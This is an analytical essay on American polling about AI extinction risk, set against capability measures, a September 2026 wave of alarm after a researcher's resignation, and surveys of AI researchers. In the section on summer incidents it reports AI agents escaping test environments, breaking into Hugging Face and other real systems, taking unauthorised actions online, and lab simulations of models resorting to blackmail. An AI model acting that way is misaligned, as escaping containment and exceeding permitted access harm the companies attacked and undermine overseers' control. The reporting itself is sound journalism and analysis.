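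## What repeated polls show, set against measured progress

Newspaper counts reflect what editors chose to print, so finding out whether readers grew more afraid requires polls that repeat the same question. The longest such series on AI and extinction comes from YouGov, which polls members of its own online panel. In April 2023 it began asking Americans how concerned they were, if at all, that AI would "cause the end of the human race on Earth", and it has repeated the question at irregular intervals.

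| Date of poll | People questioned | Very concerned | Somewhat concerned | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 April 2023 | 20,810 | 19% | 27% | 46% |
| 7–11 April 2023 | 1,000 | 18% | 28% | 46% |
| 20 November 2023 | 1,989 | 18% | 25% | 43% |
| 27 November–3 December 2024 | 1,110 | not given | not given | 36% |
| 5–7 March 2025 | 1,132 | 14% | 23% | 37% |
| 27–30 June 2025 | 1,112 | 16% | 27% | 43% |
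| 31 March–2 April 2026 | 1,099 | 18% | 27% | 45% |

The December 2024 total comes from MarketingProfs' *How Concerned Are Americans About AI?*, a summary for marketers. YouGov published two AI surveys in August 2025, but neither set of results includes the question. Its comparison by political ideology for September 2026 shows a wide split.

Concern fell by ten points between the spring of 2023 and the end of 2024, then nearly returned to its earlier level by the spring of 2026. About 40% of people were not very or not at all concerned in April 2023, compared with 38% in April 2026.

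### Whether the dip is real

A poll that finds a share *p* among *n* people has a standard error, the typical size of the error due to random sampling, of √(*p*(1 − *p*)/*n*). This is about 0.35 percentage points for the 46% of April 2023, because the sample was very large, and about 1.44 points for the 36% of December 2024. The standard error of the difference is √(0.35² + 1.44²), or about 1.5 points, so the ten-point fall is nearly seven standard errors, a gap that chance would almost never produce.

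The formula assumes a simple random sample, but YouGov polls volunteers and weights their answers to match the population, and weighting adds uncertainty. For its March 2025 poll of 1,132 people, YouGov (2025) gave a margin of error of plus or minus 4 points, compared with 2.9 from the simple formula. If both standard errors grow in that proportion, the fall is only about five standard errors, which is still far more than chance would explain.

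A difference in method could also produce a gap. The April 2023 poll had only three questions, and the extinction question came last. Of the two earlier questions, one was about AI overtaking human intelligence. The other was about the proposed six-month pause, and it mentioned a letter in which more than 1,000 technology leaders warned of "profound risks to society and humanity". Someone who has just read that may well feel more worried than usual.

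After criticism on social media and in the press, YouGov ran the poll again with 1,000 people. It dropped the question about human intelligence and moved the pause question to the end. The new version started with the likelihood of human extinction from any cause, listed AI alongside eight other threats, and let people answer that AI could not possibly end humanity (10% did). The total was again 46%.

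So question order probably does not explain the high 2023 figure. But the rerun changed several things at once, and their effects may have cancelled out, since a list of nine ways humanity could end might make people gloomy too. Both April polls also came within three weeks of the pause letter, so neither can show how worried Americans were in a quieter month.

The later surveys are easier to compare with each other. In March 2025 and again in spring 2026, YouGov surveyed about 1,100 citizens, asking about the same 15 other harms before extinction. The eight-point rise between them is nearly three standard errors after allowing for the weights, though the 2026 questionnaire (YouGov 2026) had asked people just beforehand about conscious AI and whether they trusted generals or machines more with decisions on deadly force. The smaller changes are less certain. The rise from 37% to 43% between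 March and June 2025 is only about two standard errors, and the move from 43% to 45% could easily be noise. YouGov also has no reading between November 2023 and December 2024, so the fall could have come at any point in that period.

### What "concerned" means

Concern about extinction reflects how likely people think it is, how bad it would be, and how much it has been on their minds. Someone who puts the chance at 2% can reasonably be very concerned, and may be more concerned than someone who puts it at 20%. A poll finding that 46% of Americans are concerned therefore does not imply a collective p(doom) of 46%.

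In the April 2023 rerun, YouGov asked about likelihood as well as concern, and the answers did not always match. 62% of people thought an act of God was at least somewhat likely to wipe out humanity, but only 42% were concerned about it. For AI the figures were close, at 44% and 46%. Two-thirds were at least somewhat concerned about nuclear weapons ending the human race, while only 43% were concerned about the end of the human race in general. If these answers were probabilities, that would be impossible, since nuclear war is one of the ways the human race could end. YouGov attributed this to the conjunction fallacy, the tendency to find a specific story more believable than the general event that contains it. A quarter of the sample was also concerned about an alien invasion, which suggests how readily people say yes to such questions.

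Fewer people express alarm when asked about probability. In the same month, Rethink Priorities (2023), a research organisation, questioned 2,444 American adults, partly to see whether YouGov's result would hold up when the questions were put differently. It estimated that 9% thought extinction from AI at least moderately likely within 10 years and 22% within 50 years, and that 72% worried about AI little or not at all. The two pollsters' results are compatible, because many people who seldom think about AI will say they are concerned when an interviewer raises the end of the world.

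People rank AI low when they have to choose among threats or issues. In August 2025, YouGov asked people to pick up to three of the most likely causes of human extinction, and 16% picked robots or AI, compared with 55% for nuclear war and 34% for climate change. The Argument, an American magazine, polled 3,008 voters in May and June 2026. About a quarter thought extinction from AI was likely, but only 6% put AI among their two most important issues.

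Small changes of wording matter as well. In September 2026, 73% of Americans told the Quinnipiac University Poll they were concerned that future AI systems could potentially threaten human survival. The gap between that figure and YouGov's 45% from the spring is not evidence of a surge, because far more things could potentially threaten survival than will end the human race. The direction of change in one pollster's results, when the question is put in roughly the same way each time, is therefore much more informative than the level of any one poll.

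### Two measures of what AI can do

METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, publishes an estimate of how long a task a model can manage, which it calls the model's time horizon. It starts with a collection of tasks, mostly in software and AI research, and pays skilled people to do them, recording how long they take. Then it has each AI model try the same tasks several times and scores every attempt as a success or a failure. Models nearly always succeed at tasks that take a person a minute and nearly always fail at tasks far beyond them, so METR fits a smooth curve between the two:

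*P*(success) = 1 / (1 + (*t*/*h*)^β)

Here *t* is the time the task takes a person, β sets how steeply success falls as tasks get longer, and *h* is the time horizon, the task length at which the model succeeds half the time. If *h* is one hour and β is 1, the model succeeds at 80% of 15-minute tasks and 20% of four-hour tasks. The horizon measures human working time, so a model with a one-hour horizon may finish a task of that length in three minutes.

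GPT-4, the strongest public model when YouGov first asked its question, had a horizon of about five minutes. The best models reached 30 to 40 minutes by the end of 2024 and about an hour in early 2025. In early 2026 METR's estimate passed ten hours, but its error range was several times wider than the estimate itself because METR has few tasks that long. METR has revised its tasks and some of its figures, but the trend has stayed clearly upward. Over the long run the horizon doubled about every seven months, and it doubled faster in 2024 and 2025.

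The measure's tasks come with clear instructions and a clear test of success, which much real work lacks, and they cover a narrow range of skills. A model that succeeds half the time is also not reliable. The research group Epoch AI tries to cover more skills with its capabilities index, which combines scores from dozens of tests in mathematics, science, coding and other subjects. Hardly any model has taken every test, and the old tests are too easy for new models, so Epoch cannot simply average the scores. It uses item response theory, a technique from school examinations, to estimate the difficulty of every test and the ability of every model at the same time, choosing the values that best account for all the known scores. Models that have taken both an old test and a new one let Epoch put the two tests on the same scale.

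Epoch's scale has no natural zero, so one model can't be called twice as able as another, but rates of improvement can still be compared. Epoch estimates that the best models improved at nearly twice the earlier rate from about April 2024. Americans became less worried over the same period.

### Worry and ability side by side

Public alarm did not simply track AI's ability, which rose in every row of the table. Alarm fell by about a fifth while the time horizon grew roughly sixfold. By spring 2026 the horizon was more than a hundred times GPT-4's, but the share of worried Americans was the same as in the month after GPT-4's release. The claim that fear of extinction grows steadily whatever happens is also wrong, because that fear fell for at least a year.

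The fall fits the idea that fear follows excitement about AI's benefits, which was also cooling in mid-2024. The later rise fits it badly, because worry about extinction increased by eight points in YouGov's polls between March 2025 and spring 2026, while the share of Americans who expected AI to have a positive effect on society barely changed, from 29% to 31%. Investors may have become more optimistic, but these polls surveyed the general public.

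An explanation based on events works better at the start of the series. YouGov asked its question 12 days after the pause letter, while the letter was in the news, and we would expect concern to decline afterwards if the letter had raised it temporarily. The extinction statement in May 2023 did not stop the decline, though it may have raised concern briefly between two polls. The explanation is harder to check for 2025 because the polls are months apart and something alarming about AI happens in any three months, so one can always find an event to explain a rise.

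The public may also respond to AI's abilities with a delay. Most people learn what AI can do from work, their children's homework or a friend's story rather than from test results, and METR did not publish its first time horizons until March 2025. The share of Americans using AI tools at least weekly rose from 28% in March 2025 to 37% in spring 2026, a period when concern was also rising. Heavier users were more afraid of extinction, at least in April 2023, when 63% of people who used AI tools somewhat or very often were concerned about it, against 37% of people who never used them. Frequent users may well have been younger, which would explain some of the gap. A delay of about a year would link the faster progress of 2024 to the rising concern of 2025.

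A delay can't explain the high starting point, however. Concern stood at 46% in April 2023, when few people outside the profession knew of the best models from a year earlier. The explanation also needs a separate shock from ChatGPT and the pause letter that wore off as the slower response built up. That combination is quite plausible and fits the figures, but it has enough adjustable parts to fit almost any seven numbers, so the fit is only weak evidence for it.

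A more direct test of whether people were responding to AI's ability is to ask how able they think it is. In March 2025, 60% of Americans said that AI was already more intelligent than people or was at least somewhat likely to become so. A year later only 54% did, even though worry about extinction had risen. The share who said AI already was more intelligent, or very likely would be, fell from 38% to 30%. Long-term expectations also declined. YouGov (2025) found in August 2025 that 44% expected AI to be better than professionals at creating software in ten years, and by spring 2026 that share had fallen to 37%.

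Views of what AI can do now moved a little in the other direction, with 34% calling it better than professional programmers, up from 29%. Gallup's *Americans Cool Toward AI* (2026) reports a similar result over a longer period. Between 2023 and 2026, the shares of people who thought AI was worse than a human at driving a car, giving financial advice and giving medical advice each fell by only five to seven points. Americans still rated AI below people on every task Gallup asked about in both years. If people were becoming frightened because they saw machines overtaking humans, they would not give these answers. Perhaps people react to what AI does, especially its mistakes and misuse, without concluding that it is clever.

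### Other polls and other worries

Most of the polls quoted as evidence of growing fear of AI are not about extinction. The Pew Research Center, a nonpartisan polling organisation in Washington, asks whether the growing use of AI in daily life makes people more concerned than excited, or the reverse. Pew Research Center's *Young adults in the U.S. are increasingly wary of AI* (2026) gives the whole series. The share who were more concerned was 37% in 2021 and 38% in 2022, then jumped to 52% in 2023. It was 51%, 50% and 52% in the next three years. Nearly all the increase came between the 2022 and 2023 polls, a period that includes ChatGPT's first months. Concern has stayed above its old level since then, as did the government activity that Peters and Hogwood counted.

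The overall share of adults who are more concerned than excited about AI has stayed flat since 2023, but changes among age groups have offset each other. The share rose from 42% to 55% among adults under 30 and fell from 59% to 47% among people aged 50 to 64.

Gallup and Bentley University ask in their survey whether AI does more harm than good. Overall, 40% said more harm in 2023, 31% in 2025 and 39% in 2026. The dip and recovery are much like YouGov's, though the low reading came later. Adults under 30 went from well below the national figure to well above it, with 30% saying more harm in 2023, then 27%, 36% and 47%.

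Worry about job losses is the most likely reason. In Gallup's poll, the share of under-30s who expect AI to reduce the number of American jobs rose from 62% to 75% in one year, and the share with no trust at all in how businesses use AI rose from 29% to 41%. Pew found that 73% of under-30s expected fewer jobs over the next 20 years, up from 61% in 2024, and says job loss was already among the main reasons for concern in 2021. CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (2026) reports that people who expect AI to take jobs are also more pessimistic about it in other ways. None of these polls can show whether the expectation of job losses or the wider pessimism came first.

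Quinnipiac University Poll (2026) found the sharpest change. The share of Americans who thought AI would do more harm than good in their day-to-day lives rose from 44% in April 2025 to 55% in March 2026, and the share expecting fewer jobs rose from 56% to 70%. The share of workers concerned that AI might make their own job obsolete showed another shallow dip, from 24% in May 2023 to 21% in April 2025, before rising to 30% in March 2026. Respondents were using AI more, and 51% had used it to research something, up from 37%. They were also more pessimistic about AI in education, where 64% expected more harm than good. The day-to-day figure had levelled off by September 2026, at 53%.

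These polls and YouGov's extinction question measure different things, and the people who worry differ in age. An article that quotes both as "concern about AI" mixes up two groups of people. In YouGov's April 2023 poll, 60% of adults under 30 were concerned about AI ending humanity, against 30% of those aged 65 and over. But in Pew's survey that year, 42% of the youngest group were more concerned than excited, against 61% of the oldest.

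When YouGov asked the same people about different AI harms in spring 2026, 63% were very concerned about misleading deepfakes, 54% about privacy, 45% about lost jobs and only 18% about extinction. Travis M., writing for the website Clearer Thinking, also found that misinformation, scams and authoritarian control topped a list of 16 concerns. The largest increases in YouGov's list since March 2025 were in concern about mental health, from 33% to 43%, and about a decline of human oversight in decision-making, from 47% to 57%. Of the 15 harms listed, the decline of human oversight is the closest to the fear of losing control of AI. Respondents may mean only that a bank or a hospital will let software make decisions about them, but this concern rose in step with concern about extinction, while the share very concerned about jobs slipped from 48% to 45%.

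Job worries do not explain the trend in YouGov's polls on extinction. The share of workers who thought AI would reduce the number of jobs in their own industry fell from 48% in August 2024 to 31% in June 2025 (YouGov, 2025), while concern about extinction was rising. The share concerned about losing their own job, pay or hours to AI hardly changed, at 35% in July 2023 and 36% in spring 2026.

On 10 September 2026 YouGov asked Britons whether AI ending all human life was a realistic or an unrealistic prospect. Its report that month, which followed a week of warnings from prominent people, was headlined *Britons are increasingly worried about the impact of AI*. The British question is closer to one about likelihood than the American question is, so the two countries' figures are not interchangeable, since someone can think extinction is realistic without worrying about it.

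### Liberals and conservatives

In 2023, 42% of American liberals and 45% of conservatives were concerned about AI ending humanity. By September 2026, 61% of liberals and 44% of conservatives were, according to YouGov's *Liberals are increasingly likely to worry about AI ending humanity*.

If the public simply reacts to what AI can do, it is hard to explain why concern rose in only one group. Liberals and conservatives had the same chatbots, and the time horizons grew for both. The cause must be something that differs between them, such as whom they trust, what they read or who is in government. Pew Research Center found a related shift when it asked about AI in daily life. The share of Democrats who were more concerned than excited rose from 31% in 2021 to 46% in 2023 and 51% in 2025, while the Republican share fell nine points between 2023 and 2025. Before that, Republicans had been the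 more concerned party.

The change of president in January 2025 is an obvious possible explanation, since people tend to worry more about a technology when the other party is in charge of it. But it can't fully explain the pattern, because Democrats' concern rose most between 2021 and 2023, under a Democratic president. More capable AI may also have worried both groups, with conservatives' concern holding steady only because their growing confidence in the government offset it, but the polls do not measure that. Gallup found that the share of Republicans who trust companies to use AI responsibly fell from 41% to 35% in a year, the largest drop of any political group, though Republicans remain the most trusting.

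The apparent size of the partisan gap depends heavily on the question. In a poll of 18 to 21 September 2026, YouGov found that 53% of Democrats and 29% of Republicans considered the risks of AI very serious. CBS News reported that views did not closely follow partisanship in its own YouGov poll of 2,051 adults that week. Travis M. found no significant effect of political alignment on overall concern. When YouGov asked in early 2026 whether any technology, not just AI, might end the human race, 46% of Democrats and 37% of Republicans said it might.

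The gap even reversed in August 2025, when YouGov had people choose up to three likely causes of extinction and 18% of Republicans picked AI, compared with 12% of Democrats. That reversal is mostly an effect of the three-choice limit. 56% of Democrats used one of their choices on climate change, compared with 12% of Republicans, and so had fewer left for AI.

Another weakness of YouGov's comparison by ideology is its date. The company published it in a month when warnings about AI were getting heavy news coverage, so some of the 61% may reflect a passing reaction like the one in spring 2023.

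## September 2026: how one wave of alarm began and spread

The warnings that filled the news when YouGov published its comparison of liberals and conservatives began on 8 September 2026, when Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic, the company behind the Claude models. He wrote on X that the people building AI believe it could kill everyone by the end of the decade. By the 16th, the chief executives of Anthropic and OpenAI had both called for slower development, and Politico had published a poll about the destruction of humanity. Polls taken months apart can't separate the effect of an event from that of the technology behind it, but this wave moved quickly and left dated records, so we can see what came first.

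### The summer's incidents

In July OpenAI disclosed that AI agents it was testing had escaped a controlled environment and broken into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models for other developers. OpenAI had not yet released one of the two models it was testing. Neither company knew about the intrusion at first, according to The Straits Times' *Three in four Americans say AI firms not doing enough*. Within a few weeks Anthropic and Meta acknowledged that their AI tools had also carried out hacks, according to CBS News' *Anthropic researcher says more than 10% chance AI "could kill all humans"*.

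Anthropic's disclosure covered three incidents in which Claude models reached the internet from test environments belonging to outside firms and got into real computer systems. Eastern Eye's *Why are companies unable to do anything* reports the company's explanation that the models were deliberately running without their normal cybersecurity safeguards and that mistakes in setting up the environments contributed. The UK AI Security Institute, the government body that tests new models, separately reported that Claude Mythos 5 had taken unauthorised actions on the live internet. Anthropic later froze and overhauled part of its training infrastructure because its checks were struggling to keep up with how fast it was creating new environments.

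The incidents are evidence of both careless testing and dangerous models, and it is hard to tell from outside how much each contributed. Researchers had previously worried about laboratory demonstrations, such as simulations in which models resorted to blackmail. Financial Express' *'AI could kill all humans'* correctly assured its readers that such experiments were controlled tests, but the July intrusions reached real companies.

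Politicians and AI staff reacted the same month. Members of both parties backed the AI Kill Switch Act, which would authorize Congress to switch off models that threaten the public. More than 1,300 employees of AI companies signed an open letter asking the US government to support an international effort to "deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development". Signers need not have thought extinction likely, but the letter is good evidence that unease was common inside the companies well before Coxon spoke.

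### The resignation and the replies

Coxon was 27 and had spent three years at OpenAI and then Anthropic working on pretraining, the first stage of building a model, in which it learns to predict text. He accused both companies of "racing straight to self-improving superintelligence". He thought many people at OpenAI had not grasped the stakes, while people at Anthropic understood them but believed they had to build superintelligence first because nobody else would act responsibly. Mint's *Researcher Jacob Coxon who warned 'AI could kill us all'* reports more than 125 million views for his post, though fewer people than that will have read it.

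Coxon's claims were narrower than many of the headlines. He told CNN that current models pose no risk of extinction and that the worst they could do was cause a lot of damage by hacking infrastructure. He fears an intelligence explosion. He also gave dates, which the 2023 open letter and extinction statement had not. International Business Times' *Former Anthropic Researcher Quits* quotes him telling the *Wall Street Journal* that things could be out of control by the end of 2027, and telling *WIRED* that his colleagues regarded the next year or two as "crunch time for humanity". The remark about his colleagues is one employee's account, and he had been at the company for four months.

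Evan Hubinger, who leads Anthropic's work on alignment (making AI systems behave as people intend), publicly agreed with him the next day. He put the chance that AI kills all humans within a decade at more than 10%, and said Anthropic had no plan yet for aligning a superintelligence and was "not clearly on track" to find one. Hubinger described the figure as his personal view, and he too said that the risk from current models was low. Hinton told the BBC's *Newsnight* the same day that the estimate was "not unreasonable".

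Then Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, published a post arguing for a slowdown. According to the Russian newspaper Kommersant, he feared that within 6 to 12 months a swarm of models beyond human control might take over the internet and do hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. Altman and Musk agreed with his proposal, which Business Today's *'Strong chance that we could all die'* describes as an industry-wide slowdown with regulation and independent monitoring of models during development. Altman, citing safety, also said OpenAI would not go public in 2026. Google's role is less clear, though by 15 September it was working with OpenAI and Anthropic to create a standards body.

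The companies could not simply agree to slow down, because American antitrust law might treat that as collusion. Anthropic said the industry needed a "lawful, verifiable way" to coordinate, and Coxon wanted China included. Individual companies had already held some models back. Anthropic withheld its Mythos model in April because it could escape its test environment, and OpenAI paused parts of its Astra model's development over cybersecurity. But OpenAI unveiled GPT-6 Astra in the same weeks that its chief executive was endorsing a slowdown.

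Other executives dismissed the alarm. Jensen Huang, the head of the chipmaker Nvidia, said at a Goldman Sachs conference that Coxon's comments were untrue, according to attendees who spoke to the BBC. Clément Delangue, the chief executive of Hugging Face, wrote that asking Coxon about extinction was "like asking your AC guy about climate change". Hugging Face had been the target in July, and Delangue later offered to help with Amodei's proposals.

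President Trump called the warnings a "hoax". He met several technology leaders at the White House in September and said they had signed a "constitution" to police themselves, which, as he described it, is a voluntary promise. Senator Bernie Sanders proposed a ban on developing superintelligence, and Steve Bannon, a close Trump ally, also wanted federal action. With the House of Representatives in recess until November, a quick law was unlikely.

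### What the pollsters asked

Public First, a London firm working for Politico, questioned 2,064 American adults online from 13 to 15 September. According to the Express Tribune's *Majority of Americans see risk AI could destroy humanity* (2026), 17% said it was almost certain that advanced AI would destroy humanity, 20% called the risk significant and 26% called it moderate. News coverage repeated the total, 63%. Landymore's headline, *The Majority of Americans Are Now Terrified of AI* (2026), described this majority as terrified, though it included the people who called the risk moderate. The answer options had no probabilities attached, so a person who accepted Hubinger's 10% exactly might have chosen "moderate" or "significant".

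Blaze Media's *Poll* (2026) breaks the answers down by vote in the 2024 presidential election. Equal shares of Kamala Harris's and Donald Trump's voters, 17%, thought destruction almost certain. Harris's voters were more likely to choose the next answer, that the risk was significant (26%, compared with 17% of Trump's voters).

Public First reported a margin of error of 2.2 points. CBS News and YouGov, who questioned 2,051 people from 16 to 18 September, reported 2.5. Comparison with other polls shows that the effect of question wording is much larger than sampling error of this size.

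| Poll | Who answered | What they said | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| The Argument, 29 May–3 June | 3,008 registered voters | Extinction because of AI is likely | 27% |
| Politico and Public First, 13–15 September | 2,064 adults | At least a moderate risk that advanced AI could destroy humanity | 63% |
| The same poll | The same people | A significant risk, or almost certain | 37% |
| Quinnipiac, published 30 September | Adults | Very or somewhat concerned that future AI could potentially threaten human survival | 73% |
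| ABC News, *Washington Post* and Ipsos, published 21 October | Adults | High risk of human extinction due to the growth of AI | 33% |

The Argument's figure is from *25% of voters think AI could end humanity and don't care* (Jain, 2026), and the October one is from The Pulse of NH's *Most Americans say AI is bad for society, oppose more data centers*. Most of the spread comes from differences in how much a respondent had to believe to be counted. Quinnipiac's loosely worded question required the least, while the three stricter ones produced 27%, 37% and 33%. Those three figures are weak evidence of a rise followed by a partial fall, because the questions differed and the first went only to registered voters.

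Wording mattered just as much when pollsters asked what to do. When Public First offered a choice between pausing AI because it is already "good enough" and continuing for its benefits, 48% chose the pause and 31% chose to continue. Quinnipiac University Poll offered four options, and 47% chose to slow down, while only 30% chose to stop developing powerful systems until someone could evaluate their safety. CBS News also found that most people would slow AI and few would stop it. A newspaper could therefore have accurately reported that nearly half of Americans wanted a halt, or that fewer than a third did.

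The same goes for general opinions of AI. In the Reuters/Ipsos poll of 1,277 adults that ended on 20 September, 39% said AI was having a negative effect on society and 11% a positive one, while the other half were unsure or did not answer. In ABC's poll a month later, almost nobody was undecided, and 57% called AI bad for society against 42% who called it good. *No matter how you ask, more Americans are negative than positive* (Roser, 2026) compares five surveys and finds that many people choose a middle answer when one is offered, as 37% did in a recent Pew survey. Negative views outnumbered positive ones in all five.

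Even at the height of the alarm, most people worried more about people using AI for harm than about AI acting on its own. When Quinnipiac asked which concerned them more, 52% chose people using AI to harm humanity and 33% chose autonomous AI agents doing so. CBS and YouGov didn't make respondents choose, and found that most Americans worried that AI models would act on their own to harm people, but even more worried that people would use the models for harm. Many of the 73% who feared for human survival were therefore thinking of harm caused by people using AI.

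### What set it off

The British magazine *Prospect* found it odd that a junior researcher had sparked the frenzy, and odder still that the claims were "nothing new". It noted that Bostrom's book, Stephen Hawking's warnings and the book by Yudkowsky and Soares had made similar claims for years. It suggested that Coxon's posts may have been the final straw after growing unease about AI. That is plausible, but it would explain any trigger equally well, and it does little to explain why the alarm began in September rather than July.

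The alarm may have spread partly because of who raised it. Coxon left Anthropic after four months, and its staff have to stay six months before any of their shares vest, so he gave up money to speak out. He could argue that he had nothing to gain from talking up the company's value. That may have made him more credible than the leaders of AI companies, whose warnings many people suspect are advertising. In the Politico poll, 26% thought AI leaders who warned of extinction were marketing their products, though about half thought they meant it. Quinnipiac found that 74% had little or no trust in those leaders.

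Yet people had made sacrifices to leave AI companies before. Hinton, who had far more authority than Coxon, left Google in 2023 to speak freely, and both OpenAI and Anthropic had already lost prominent people in disagreements over safety. Coxon also told Axios that he had not seen Anthropic compromise safety to beat competitors, so his thread did not expose any particular misconduct. Unusually, people of higher and higher rank quickly agreed with him: the company's own head of alignment science, a Nobel laureate, and then the chief executive he had just accused of gambling with people's lives. Their agreement made it hard for journalists to ignore a story they might have passed over after the first post.

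The linguist Emily Bender objected that the news treated anyone inside the industry as an expert and put critics in the "sceptics box". She has a point about Coxon, since working on pretraining does not make someone an authority on extinction. Her objection is weaker against Hubinger, who works on the problem in dispute, though he was still giving a personal estimate with no published calculation behind it.

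The incidents alone can't explain the timing. If the July disclosures had been enough, public opinion should have jumped in late July or August. On the one question that Reuters/Ipsos asked in both August and September, the share calling AI's impact negative rose only from 36% to 39%. If the August sample was about as large as September's, that is roughly one and a half standard errors, which chance could easily produce. But the incidents probably made Coxon easier to believe. He could point to agents that had broken into another company's systems without being told to, and he called the Hugging Face attack a "warning shot". The 2023 pause letter had no comparable event to cite.

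Technical progress explains why insiders were frightened better than it explains why the public was. On 6 September, two days before the resignation, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, published an essay, "An Alien Mind". He wrote that the company's internal results had made him more confident that the current pace could extend into recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems help to build better ones. He called for "extreme caution". Readers outside the company could not see those results. Coxon and Hubinger worked where such systems are made, and their alarm fits the idea that people who see results early become alarmed early. Huang and Delangue are insiders too, and were not alarmed, but one sells chips and the other hosts models, and neither job involves trying to control the strongest systems. (Selling chips also gives Huang a reason to be calm.)

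Most likely, rapid progress and the summer's accidents worried people inside the companies, one of them said so at some personal sacrifice, his seniors backed him, and the press carried the warning to people who had seen none of the evidence. We can't tell from one case how much each step mattered, because all of them were present and we have no September without them for comparison. But the case does show that a warning can spread without containing a new claim, and that a letter with 1,300 signatures can set off less alarm than one resignation.

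### October and November

Alarm continued into October but widened to other subjects. Of the risks in ABC's October poll, extinction was rated high by the fewest people, at 33%, compared with 73% for AI hacking secure computer systems, 65% for the loss of many jobs, 62% for people losing the ability to make their own decisions and 54% for rising inequality. The poll also found that about two-thirds of Americans opposed building new data centres, and the headline included this finding. Congressional elections were approaching, and residents could fight plans for a data centre in their own neighbourhood.

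Questions that pollsters asked both before and after the wave show little change in how worried people were. Quinnipiac's figure for harm in daily life had already levelled off. Tech Newsday's *Majority of Americans say AI is moving too fast, poll finds* (2026) reports that 71% told YouGov in May that AI was moving too fast. Scripps News' *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast* (2026), published on 8 October, gives a figure of 64%. A different organisation ran the second poll, so the lower figure doesn't prove that people had calmed down, but it is no sign of a lasting surge.

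Fear of extinction in particular may have risen more. The closest thing to a repeated measure is YouGov's comparison by ideology. In September, conservatives were about as concerned as Americans as a whole had been in the spring, and liberals were far more concerned. If moderates fell between the two groups, the national figure could have been anywhere from unchanged to much higher. After the 2023 pause letter, concern took eight to twenty months to reach its low point, so two months would be too short to see a similar decline.

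AI also produced its most striking mathematical results in October and November. If public fear closely followed AI's abilities, those results should have brought a second wave of alarm. The October polls came too early to test this properly, but the answers to ABC's questions suggest a reason to doubt it. People were most afraid of AI breaking into computers, which they had just read about, and a mathematical proof doesn't threaten them in that way. A researcher who expects AI to automate research may find the same proof much more alarming than the break-in.

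The public's hopes for AI did not rise along with its fear. Only 11% in the Reuters/Ipsos poll thought AI was good for society, and in October barely a third saw a big chance of it making everyday tasks easier. This counts against the idea that alarm is only the negative side of commercial excitement. The business news was mixed. Altman had put off OpenAI's sale of shares, but a report on 16 September said the company was considering a $1.2 trillion funding round. Huang greeted GPT-6 Astra by declaring that artificial general intelligence had arrived. Unlike the public, he had the highest hopes for AI and no fear of it.

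Unlike earlier waves, this one left dates that can be checked. Amodei's 6 to 12 months end between March and September 2027, and Coxon's "end of next year" is December 2027. Both men spoke of what could happen, so an uneventful 2027 would not strictly refute them, but it would be a fair reason to trust their next dates less.

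## What surveys of AI researchers and engineers found

Jacob Coxon spoke for his colleagues when he wrote that the people building AI believe it could kill everyone, but he based this on his own conversations. Surveys reach more people, and some go back far enough to show whether expert alarm rose and fell with the public's. The first organised attempt to find out what leading researchers thought found very little alarm.

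### The 2009 panel

In 2008 Eric Horvitz, then president of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI), a leading scientific society, convened a panel on the future of AI. The members corresponded for several months and met at Asilomar, California, in February 2009. AAAI's *Asilomar Meeting on Long-Term AI Futures* lists 25 of them, including Andrew Ng and Oren Etzioni, who both later publicly criticized fears of superintelligence.

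In *AAAI Presidential Panel on Long-Term AI Futures*, the panel's chairs, Horvitz and Selman (2009), reported "overall skepticism" about an intelligence explosion and large-scale loss of control. The subgroup on these outcomes wanted to tell the public how unlikely they were and why scientists felt comfortable. But the panel also wanted more research into verifying what complex systems might do, and some members wanted a better definition of "intelligence explosion" before anyone judged how likely one was. Another subgroup warned that criminals or hostile governments might one day build malware that learns about its victims, though the panel knew of no attempts.

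Experts' mood had little connection to the public's. Horvitz and Selman wrote that AI scientists openly called their own progress "somewhat disappointing in its pace", while a book and a forthcoming film about the singularity were exciting people outside the field. If researchers simply caught the public's excitement, the panel should have been more worried than it was.

Bart Selman described what happened next in *Intelligence Explosion*, an undated set of slides on the website of the Future of Life Institute, the nonprofit that later organised the pause letter. He wrote that the panel's members had thought the warnings of 2009 alarmist and perhaps "over-hyped", partly because they came from outside AI, but that five years later a good fraction of researchers had changed their minds. His main explanation was that machines had begun to see and hear after more than fifty years of failure,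 so decades of work on planning and reasoning could now connect to the real world. He added that the field had not predicted this, and that many researchers had given up on the neural networks responsible. This is one man's impression of his colleagues, given to an organisation that wanted them to worry. Still, he had chaired the sceptical panel himself, and he attributed the change to a technical result.

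### The first surveys and the 5% median

The philosopher Vincent Müller and Bostrom ran the first well-known survey in 2012 and 2013, and reported it in *Future progress in artificial intelligence* (2016). They wrote to 549 people in four groups: two sets of conference participants, the members of a Greek AI association and the 100 most cited authors in the field. Of these, 170 (31%) replied. The survey asked when machines would be able to carry out most human professions at least as well as a typical person. The median year by which respondents gave this an even chance ranged from 2040 to 2050, depending on the group.

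On average, respondents gave about a one-in-three chance that the long-run result would be bad or extremely bad for humanity. Later writers have misreported this figure. For instance, Brauner, Glawe and colleagues (2025), in *Perception Gaps in Risk, Benefit, and Value Between Experts and Public*, treat it as the share of experts who expected a bad outcome. Respondents as a whole put the chance of an existential catastrophe at 18%, but the most cited authors put it at 8%. Nearly two-thirds of the people from conferences on artificial general intelligence replied, compared with 29% of the most cited authors, so enthusiasts had an outsized influence on the overall figures.

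AI Impacts, a Berkeley research group led by Katja Grace, has produced the longest series of these surveys. It writes to everyone it can reach who has recently published at leading AI conferences. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Stewart and colleagues, 2024) describes the 2023 round, which went to about 20,000 people. Respondents estimated when unaided machines would be able to do every task better and more cheaply than human workers, and the probability that the long-run effect of such machines would be "extremely bad", such as human extinction.

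| Year | Who answered | Response rate | Even chance of machines outdoing people at every task | Median chance of an extremely bad outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 352 authors from two conferences | 21% | 2061 | 5% |
| 2022 | 738 authors from the same two conferences | 17% | 2060 | 5% |
| 2023 | 2,778 authors from five conferences and a journal | 15% | 2047 | 5% |

The forecast date for human-level AI barely moved in six years, although GPT-3 appeared in that time, and then moved 13 years earlier in little more than a year. The 2022 survey closed before ChatGPT's release, and the next one took place in October 2023, after GPT-4, the pause letter and the extinction statement. Any of these could have moved the date, but the median answer on extinction did not change. It seems that the new systems led the typical researcher to expect human-level AI sooner and that the warnings had little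 effect.

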